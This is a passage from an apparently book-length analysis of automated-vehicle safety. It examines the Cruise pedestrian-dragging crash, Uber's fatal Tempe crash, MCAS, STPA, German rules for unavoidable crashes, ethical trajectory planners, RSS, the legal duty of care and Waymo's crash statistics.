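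Exponent is less convincing on the first impact, where it concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even by reacting to the Nissan's collision with her. But Exponent also calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented any contact. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that, which should be enough time for a computer to react if it recognises the danger. A human driver would probably have been too slow. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts, and Exponent estimates that a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus at least 1.1 seconds to brake.

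The robotaxi used a deep-learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move. The model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the robotaxi's lane in time, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planning system did not account for a possible collision between them or how it would affect the robotaxi. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk, because California law requires drivers to slow down there. A cautious rule would have left more room for an error that the learned model did not predict.

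### Why the robotaxi pulled over

After detecting the impact, the robotaxi used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where on its body the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was mostly hidden from the laser sensors used for this tracking, which detected only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the robotaxi, when she was actually in front of it.

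The collision protocol then chose a response based partly on the type of object and the location of the impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. Because the robotaxi had recorded a side impact, it tried to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a label on its map misplaced the lane's edge, so it did not classify its current position as a valid place to stop. Exponent calls the incorrect recording of a side impact the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor.

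The failure to recognise the pedestrian consistently contributed to the late braking but did not cause this decision. (Unstable classification also played a part in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.) The protocol sensibly allowed for classification errors by treating anything that was not a vehicle as a person, but it did not allow for errors in the person's position.

The published analysis describes the prediction model as learned, but redactions hide many details of how the robotaxi detected and tracked objects. The choice between staying in place and pulling over, however, appears to have followed a written protocol. The protocol responded as designed for a side impact, although the impact was not at the side.

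The protocol is still open to criticism. The robotaxi moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, although it had just hit something it was treating as a person. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the robotaxi was still pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Under a rule that required waiting, the robotaxi's error about the impact location would have done much less harm.

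Cruise's staff also acted on an inaccurate description of the crash. They first classed it as minor because remote assistance had called it a "minor collision", and they did not raise it to the most serious level until about two hours after the impact.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, which Cruise submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, identifies the part of the software that detects a collision and chooses whether to pull over or stay put. According to NHTSA, Cruise said this part could make a vehicle pull over when it should stay put, including after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. The remedy was a software update for the supervised test fleet, and NHTSA reported that driverless vehicles would also get it before returning to service. The recall dealt with behaviour after a collision, not the failure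 to anticipate that the Nissan might throw the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path.

### When stopping causes harm

The robotaxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stopped or otherwise stable state that an automated vehicle is meant to enter when it cannot continue. Koopman points out that the name overstates the requirement. The standard definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

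Cruise graded its vehicles' responses to faults by how well the vehicle could still drive. The vehicle would pull over for a moderate fault and stop in its lane if it lost its main driving system completely. This scale measured the vehicle's condition, but the safest response also depends on where people are. Pulling over, usually a sensible response to a faulty sensor, is very dangerous when someone is under the vehicle.

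One of these fault responses eventually stopped the dragging. The difference in wheel speeds triggered it, while the robotaxi still had not recognised that a person was underneath. Without this response, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

A vehicle that remains stationary can also cause harm, and on a fast road it can be deadly. Cruise vehicles had previously blocked traffic and obstructed emergency services in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged the company to make its vehicles pull over quickly.

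Two Tesla drivers died in crashes in October 2025 after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the website Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with the US regulator. In Florida, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4, and a truck knocked it into another truck. In Arizona, a Model 3 stopped on a freeway shortly after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind.

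Tesla's reports list a driver assistance system as verified to be engaged in both cases, but this does not show that the system commanded either stop. The public versions omit the crash description, the software version and whether the system was within its intended operating area, so it is unclear why the cars stopped, what the drivers did beforehand and whether a deliberate safety response was involved. A fault, a false detection or a response to an inattentive driver would each need a different repair.

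These crashes show why "when in doubt, stop" is an inadequate specification for a fast road. They are not direct evidence about driverless vehicles, because the cars also had drivers who were supposed to supervise them.

### Did it help that people could read the rules?

MCAS seems a good test of the claim that readable rules are easier to trust, because its main behaviour can be described in a few sentences. A reviewer could read that the software lowers the nose when the angle of attack is high, and reasonably approve. But the software only had a sensor reading of the angle, which could be wrong. The danger is much easier to see in the rule it actually applied, which was closer to "if one sensor reports a high angle, lower the nose, and repeat if the report stays high".

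The Cruise protocol has the same gap. A reviewer could accept the rule "After a minor side impact, pull over" without asking how often the tracking data are wrong during a collision. That question is easier to notice if the rule is written as "If the last tracking data place the object beside the vehicle, pull over." As with the drone's labels, a proof that the program follows its rule would not have caught the false information. The smart home's faulty rule, by contrast, failed even when all its information was correct.

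Few reviewers had a clear view of these systems, so it would be unfair to blame readability alone. JATR found that the FAA had inadequate awareness of MCAS and had delegated a high percentage of the aircraft's approvals to Boeing's own staff. In the published Cruise analysis, the tables for the collision protocol are blacked out. A rule's readability is useful only if the right people are given the rule and told which sensors it depends on and the assumptions behind it.

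Readable rules were useful after the accidents because investigators could identify the repeated command in MCAS and the side-impact branch in the Cruise protocol, and engineers could change them. An equally specific cause would be harder to find and repair in a neural network. But readable rules did not guarantee that anyone would notice the danger before people got hurt.

### Redundant sensors

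An obvious fix is to use more than one measurement. With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but may be unable to tell which reading is wrong. With three, it can usually reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. If the software had compared the two sensors, a difference of 20 or 59 degrees would have been a good reason for MCAS to do nothing, provided the pilots could manage without it.

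Extra sensors help only if the software uses them together. The 737 MAX had a second angle-of-attack sensor. The Cruise vehicle had a camera that showed the pedestrian's legs throughout the dragging, and its wheels registered unusual resistance. Both vehicles therefore had data that conflicted with the false information their rules were applied to. Redundancy can also fail when a single cause, such as ice or dirt, affects every sensor.

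### Looking for hazards without a broken part

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. They first list the losses they want to prevent and map the connections between controllers, sensors, people and machinery. They then ask how each command could be unsafe and what could lead a controller to give it. The table applies STPA's four standard questions to the two accidents.

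| How could a command be unsafe? | MCAS | Cruise robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed. | No nose-down command when the angle really is high | No early braking after the Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| The controller gives it when it is harmful. | Nose-down command in response to a false reading | Pulling over with a person underneath |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. | Another command before the pilots have corrected the last one | Moving before remote staff have checked the scene |
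| It lasts too long or stops too soon. | Stabiliser movement continuing after the angle is safe | Pulling over continuing after a wheel slips |

The second question would have been useful to Cruise because it does not depend on foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash. According to Koopman, staff later described the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They could still have asked the ordinary question "What if we pull over with someone underneath?", because a person could end up under a car in many ways.

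However, an analyst who starts with a dangerous command also has to find what could cause it and what else those causes would do. Boeing tested an unwanted nose-down movement without the false reading that could cause it, so the test left out the other alerts that reading would have triggered.

The method depends on its users drawing the system correctly, and it produces a list of scenarios and requirements rather than a probability of harm. Boeing might still have accepted the risk if its analysts had found the right scenario but kept assuming that pilots would act immediately.

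The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken, but a function is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for conditions that can expose such weaknesses, improve the function or restrict its use, and test both known situations and ones they had not anticipated. They aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small.

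The Cruise crash fits this description well. Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed. Koopman cites the standard to argue that engineers need to consider inadequate functions as well as defects. The 737 MAX crashes are a mixed case, because a false sensor reading started the sequence, but the software and the assumptions about pilots made it much more dangerous.

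### Acting on uncertainty

A controller can also track how uncertain its information is. The Cruise protocol apparently received a single answer, "side impact". A probability would have allowed a more cautious decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that blocking the lane for a minute does 1 unit of harm and that pulling over with a person underneath does 1,000. If p is the probability that someone is underneath, pulling over has an expected harm of 1,000p, so staying is better whenever p is above 0.1%. Even if the robotaxi had been 99% sure of a side impact, the remaining 1% chance that someone was underneath would have been ten times the level needed to justify staying still.

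On a freeway, the harm from blocking a lane might be rated 200 instead of 1, because another vehicle could hit the stationary car at high speed. The threshold would then rise to 20%, so the same calculation can lead to different actions on different roads.

The calculation depends on an accurate probability. If the tracker were wrong but reported that it was almost certain, the robotaxi would pull over just as it did under the original protocol. Engineers would have to test whether the reported uncertainty is accurate during collisions, when objects are close, partly hidden and moving in unfamiliar ways, but they have few real examples to test it on. Where they cannot trust the reported uncertainty, a fixed rule to wait for a person's confirmation may be safer, as long as the vehicle is in a safe place to wait.

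## Crashes that cannot be avoided: who is put at risk

The Cruise protocol controlled what the robotaxi did after it hit someone. Uber's engineers had written a rule for the last second before a collision, and it was in use on 18 March 2018, when one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The rule determined who bore the risk, though it did not involve choosing between victims.

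### A rule that held back the brakes

The car was a modified Volvo, driving itself at night with an operator supervising from behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB report on the crash, Uber's software handled as an emergency any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

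When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a period called "action suppression", while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alert prompted her to. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard just to make the collision less severe.

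Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. Software under development sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the report does not give the number that followed sudden braking.

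| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay still. |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | It now has her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | It predicts that she will be fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins. |
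| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The delay ends. The software sounds an alert and plans to slow gently. |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned turn. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The delay and the limit on how quickly braking could build up both mattered. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. A rough calculation, which ignores the slowing for the turn, suggests that the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph even if braking had begun at once. After the crash, Uber raised the limit from 5 to 20. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which is much easier to survive.

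The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable on technical grounds in a system under development, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

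Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. In designing the original rule, Uber had weighed the harm of unnecessary braking against the harm to someone in the road, but it had given no value to hitting that person more slowly once a collision was unavoidable.

### What Germany decided

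Germany was early to set public rules for unavoidable crashes. In 2016, its transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. They require manufacturers to prevent dilemmas as far as possible, for example through better brakes or by restricting cars to roads they can handle. When harm is unavoidable, cars must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.

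The Commission knew that putting people before property could sometimes cause greater harm. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damaging a power line might black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because cars could not yet predict such consequences, and a simple rule would prevent the most harm in most cases.

The Commission concluded that no program for choosing between one life and another could be "ethically unquestionable". Part of its reasoning comes from criminal law. In 1915, the German jurist Josef Kohler described a car that can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead and on both sides. He said the driver should not be punished for steering into one of them. But a court that excuses a driver judges one person's split-second reaction after the event, whereas a programmer has months to think and decides for every car that runs the software.

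Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but states that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

The Commission reconciled the last two parts of the rule by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but it is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody knows who will be harmed. Similarly, a car could have a general policy of injuring as few people as possible if the policy reduced the risk to every road user equally. This condition is hard to meet, because a car that steers towards one person to spare three gives more protection to people who walk in groups than to people who walk alone. The Commission also admitted that its members had not agreed on cases where several people are already in immediate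 danger and the only question is how many can be saved.

The Commission left a similar gap between passengers and bystanders. In one of its examples, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over a cliff. It held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves merely because they are using a car. But under rule 9, people who help create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Together, these principles seem to rule out both going over the cliff and hitting the children.

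### What the German law lets engineers check

According to the Library of Congress (2021), Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce damage, and to give the highest priority to human life. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not count one person's life for more than another's because of traits such as sex, age or state of health.

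| Question | What the law requires | How engineers could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Do age and sex count? | No weighting by either | Change only that characteristic in the planner's input and confirm that its choice stays the same |
| Do people come before property? | Highest priority for human life | Search for cases where the car injures someone to avoid damage to property |
| Does the number of people count? | No explicit answer | Nothing to check until someone decides |
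| Do passengers come before bystanders? | No explicit answer | Nothing to check until someone decides |

The law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* says the law does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments". A manufacturer could therefore argue that its cars are allowed to count potential victims, although a court might see this as offsetting victims against one another.

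The check on age and sex is easiest if the planner never receives that information. But a car could pass it and still put children at greater risk, for example if its neural network detects small figures less reliably. A car could also fail the check for a good reason, because a child near the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, and the car should slow down more for the child. The law forbids weighting lives by age when harm is unavoidable, which is different from using age to predict movement, but a test of the output alone may not distinguish the two.

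The 2021 law left some details of approval open. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr issued a separate ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), for vehicles that drive themselves within defined operating areas. A law of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance. In a 2026 overview, researchers at the Bundestag, the German parliament, describe Germany as an international pioneer in legislation on automated driving.

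### Distributing risk by formula

A car can rarely predict a collision with certainty. It usually has several possible paths, each with some probability of a collision, and the choice among them affects how much risk each person bears. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) implemented this idea in working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They were concerned that buyers have an incentive to choose cars that protect passengers above all else, which could leave pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk.

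At every time step, their planner generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path. The risk is

R = p × H,

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause, from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible). A neural network supplies the probabilities by predicting where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The formula for harm comes from US crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed, on the part of the vehicle involved, and on whether a vehicle protects the person.

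Pedestrians fare so badly because a collision changes their speed far more than the car's. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the planner's formula gives a change in speed of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and about 0.5 for the car. The formula does not include age, sex or damage to property.

The planner then discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. It might, for example, wait behind a cyclist because overtaking is too risky. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the maximum, it keeps them all and minimises the cost of risk alone. Unlike Uber's rule, this still favours braking when a crash is unavoidable, because a slower impact does less harm.

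The cost of risk combines four principles:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk to everyone.
- The equality principle minimises the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- The maximin principle minimises the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle reduces the weight of risks to people who helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

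### When the principles disagree

Suppose a van pulls out in front of an automated car carrying one passenger. The car can swerve left, with a 4% chance of hitting an oncoming car, or right, with a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist. If the cars collide, the harm to each person in them would be 0.3. If the car hits the cyclist, the harm to the cyclist would be 0.9. These numbers are invented.

| | Swerve left | Swerve right |
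|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 1.2% | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 1.2% | 0 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0 | 1.8% |
| Total risk | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Highest risk to one person | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Minimising the total risk means swerving right, towards the cyclist. Protecting the worst-off person means swerving left, whether that is the person facing the highest risk or the greatest possible harm. The arithmetic is correct for both choices, so verification cannot show which is better.

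The maximin principle is hard to defend if the chance of hitting the cyclist falls to one in a million. The greatest possible harm on the right is still 0.9, so the principle still favours the left, with its 4% chance of a crash. The drone's strict ranking had a similar problem, because it gave a remote risk to a person the same label as a probable one. Geisslinger and colleagues tried to correct the maximin principle by raising the harm to a power, which reduces its value. But a harm of 1 stays at 1 whatever the power, so the correction has the least effect on the worst injuries. The designers could also give the principle less weight in the total.

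The equality principle can have an even stranger result, for example when two paths have the same greatest possible harm and the planner gives equal weight to the average risk and the difference in risk.

| | First person's risk | Second person's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1% | 3% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Path B | 2% | 3% | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The planner prefers path B, although it is worse for the first person and no better for the second. Philosophers call the objection to such a choice the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer could avoid this choice here by giving equality less than half the weight of the average. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests as an example and did not recommend any particular values.

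The printed formula for responsibility also seems to contain an error. It averages risk over the number of people but does not divide the deduction for responsibility by that number. With four road users, each person's risk has a weight of one quarter in the average, but the deduction for someone whose responsibility is one half has a weight of one half. This part of the formula therefore rewards the planner for putting that person at greater risk, which contradicts Geisslinger and colleagues' statement that the planner never tries to increase the risk to a responsible person without any benefit. The mistake may be only in the write-up.

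### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

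Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but it exposed other people to significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants because a collision would injure them more seriously.

This is good evidence that the planner does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence that it would make roads safer, because the comparison measured risk with the same model the planner used to minimise it. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and their results were less clear, with the ethical and selfish planners causing similar total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number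 of crashes.

The model accounts only for uncertainty about where other people will go. It would not cover the errors in the Cruise accident, where the robotaxi got the pedestrian's position wrong, or in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying the woman. As with the drone's labels, proving that the planner always picks the path with the lowest cost would not reveal such errors.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that existing planners do not account for how risk looks from different road users' perspectives. Its planner can switch between these perspectives, so engineers can compare a path that is best for the car with one that is best for a cyclist. Someone still has to choose between them, but the comparison makes that choice easier to inspect. The paper also acknowledges that driving ethics is hard to define objectively and therefore hard to measure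 or control.

### Do trolley cases help?

The swerving example resembles a trolley problem, except that its outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters, and they dispute several separate premises.

One difference between the trolley problem and a real crash is how certain the outcomes are. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out that the person at the trolley's switch knows who will die under each option, but a car has only estimates. They argue that choosing between risks raises different moral questions from choosing between known outcomes. For example, most people think it is permissible to drive to the shops, although this puts others at some small risk of death.

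Nyholm and Smids also argue that the people who decide how cars will respond are in a different position from the person at the switch in a trolley case, who is alone, has moments to act and did not create the danger. Manufacturers, regulators and others decide in advance for a whole class of situations, and they can be morally and legally responsible for the results, a consideration that trolley cases exclude by design.

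Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), questions whether cars will face such choices. In a trolley case, a car has too little control to avoid a crash but enough to determine who is hit. He thinks this combination will be rare and that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning left across traffic, deserve more attention. Driving slightly faster in these situations may add little risk on one trip, but the risk adds up when thousands of cars use the same software.

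The transport researcher Noah Goodall reaches a similar conclusion in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). A car distributes risk even when nobody is about to crash. If it moves half a metre away from a lorry, it may move half a metre closer to a cyclist. Risk management covers these everyday decisions as well as emergencies.

Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He accepts that real cars may never face one, but argues that the cases can still help people find and test moral principles, much as a frictionless surface is useful in physics. If uncertainty and responsibility matter, philosophers can add them to the simple case one at a time and see how the answer changes. Engineers who use machine learning also need principles, because they have to decide which behaviour to reward.

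The Tempe crash supports Himmelreich and Goodall. The important decisions there were how many false alarms to tolerate and how hard to brake, and a debate about whom to hit would have addressed neither. But Keeling also has a point, because risk management still requires a principle for choosing between the lowest total risk and the lowest risk to the worst-off person. Trolley cases were meant to clarify that sort of choice. They seem useful for comparing principles but a poor guide to which engineering decisions matter most.

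### What forty million answers can justify

If philosophers cannot agree, designers could ask the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. The scenarios differed in the number of people, their age, sex and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

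The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength between groups of countries. For example, the preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group that included many Asian countries.

These results can help predict which rules the public will object to, and they are good evidence that a manufacturer cannot assume one set of preferences fits every country. But they are weak evidence of what whole populations think, because participants chose to visit the site and many were young men.

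The survey also cannot supply the weights for a planner like the one that Geisslinger and colleagues built. Every outcome was certain, so the answers do not show how much extra risk to a passenger people would accept to protect a cyclist. Participants also had to pick a victim, and a preference that appears only when a survey forces a choice is a poor basis for programming a car. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it.

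Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. German law forbids weighting lives by age, and it would be odd to drop that protection because surveys find a worldwide preference for saving the young. Surveys are more persuasive where the law allows several defensible options, as it does for how cautiously a car should overtake.

### Specifying a duty instead

Engineers can also avoid ranking victims by specifying how a careful car must behave towards everyone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, takes this approach. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses common-sense driving rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where its view is limited.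 If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

The rule about hitting a car from behind requires a minimum gap of

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. During that time, the car behind accelerates at no more than a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.

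Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The car behind takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4 or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8. The gap must be at least

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
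|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |

If every assumption holds and the car starts to brake as soon as the gap shrinks to the minimum, it will never hit the car in front. This is a closed-loop property, and its proof resembles the one for the control envelope described earlier. But someone has to choose the values to assume, and that choice has ethical consequences. If the designers assume that the car in front will never brake harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap is about 8 metres shorter than if they assume 8 m/s². If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind could hit it at about 8 metres per second.

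IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that safety models for automated vehicles should include, but does not set their values. Agreeing on values is hard because a very cautious car leaves gaps that other drivers move into, and it then has to slow down again to restore its distance.

RSS does not rank potential victims. If someone steps out too close for the car to stop, the car brakes and may swerve only if swerving would not cause another crash. In the swerving example, the car might have to stay behind the van and brake, even if either swerve carried less total risk. The formula cannot settle the disagreement between supporters, who would say that a car should not transfer danger to an uninvolved cyclist, and critics, who would say that the rule can lead to more injuries.

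### The legal duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues propose basing an automated car's behaviour on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Traffic law already assigns duties to every road user. The car would follow traffic rules in normal driving but could break a minor one if safety required it, for example by crossing a solid line to give a cyclist room.

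The duty also applies in an emergency. If an oncoming driver swerves into the car's lane, the car must reasonably try to avoid the crash. But it may not hit a lawfully riding cyclist to do so, because it owes the cyclist a duty of care as well. The proposal therefore resolves many apparent dilemmas without comparing the value of the people involved.

Under a duty of care, the car must do what a careful driver would do, even for someone who has broken the rules. The responsibility principle in the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues would instead give less weight to the risk to that person. They acknowledge that responsibility is hard to judge, since a car cannot easily tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life.

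Tempe is a good test of this difference. The NTSB found that the woman had violated Arizona law by crossing where she did, and that drugs may have impaired her judgement. But she was in plain view about 243 feet ahead when the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The car had a duty to brake then, despite her mistake. Engineers could turn this into a closed-loop test by requiring a car to stop wherever an attentive driver could.

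Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark. It requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on how to write those principles. The standard is easier to accept than a ranking of victims because society already applies something like it to people. But it is vague, since experts may disagree about what a careful driver would have done. A computer that reacts faster than any person should also arguably meet a higher standard.

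The duty of care gives less guidance when everyone in danger is owed the same duty. If a car's brakes fail and people are crossing lawfully on both sides, the law may accept either choice as reasonable. The designers must then choose a principle, such as minimising total risk or protecting the worst-off person, or let the car continue on its path. The Ethics Commission suggested that an independent public agency collect lessons from crashes involving automated vehicles. Such an agency could show how often these cases happen and whether the designers' choice made them worse.

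## What a robotaxi fleet's record shows about rare emergencies

Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, has driven far enough without human drivers for researchers to compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The results strongly favour Waymo's cars. But the comparison combines all kinds of driving, and even a fleet this large meets any particular kind of rare emergency only a few times.

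### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires, and estimates human drivers' crash rates from police records and mileage in the areas where it operates.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
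|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or suffers a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Someone suffers any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures imply that average human drivers would have had about 58 fatal or serious crashes over the same distance, and that Waymo's cars had about three. Waymo counts crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside its cars.

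The human crash rates depend partly on estimates. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo considers the mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

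The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using descriptions of crashes that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. It includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because the human figures come from police records. For example, it counts any crash that set off an airbag but excludes a scraped undercarriage.

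IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and compared them with a baseline of 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and people had 4.06 (Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*), so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance alone. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

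The study is valuable because people outside Waymo decided which crashes to count. But those decisions required judgement, and the mileage still came from Waymo, the only company that publishes its mileage. Teoh and colleagues consider sorting crash descriptions by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

Both comparisons evaluate a system that is now largely learned. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a large neural network that combines the sensor readings, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Smaller networks, trained to imitate the large one, run in the car, and a separate layer checks the paths they produce. The crash figures measure the whole system, so they cannot show how often the checking layer prevented a crash the networks would have caused.

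### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a certain kind of crash. If such crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, the chance of such a record would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

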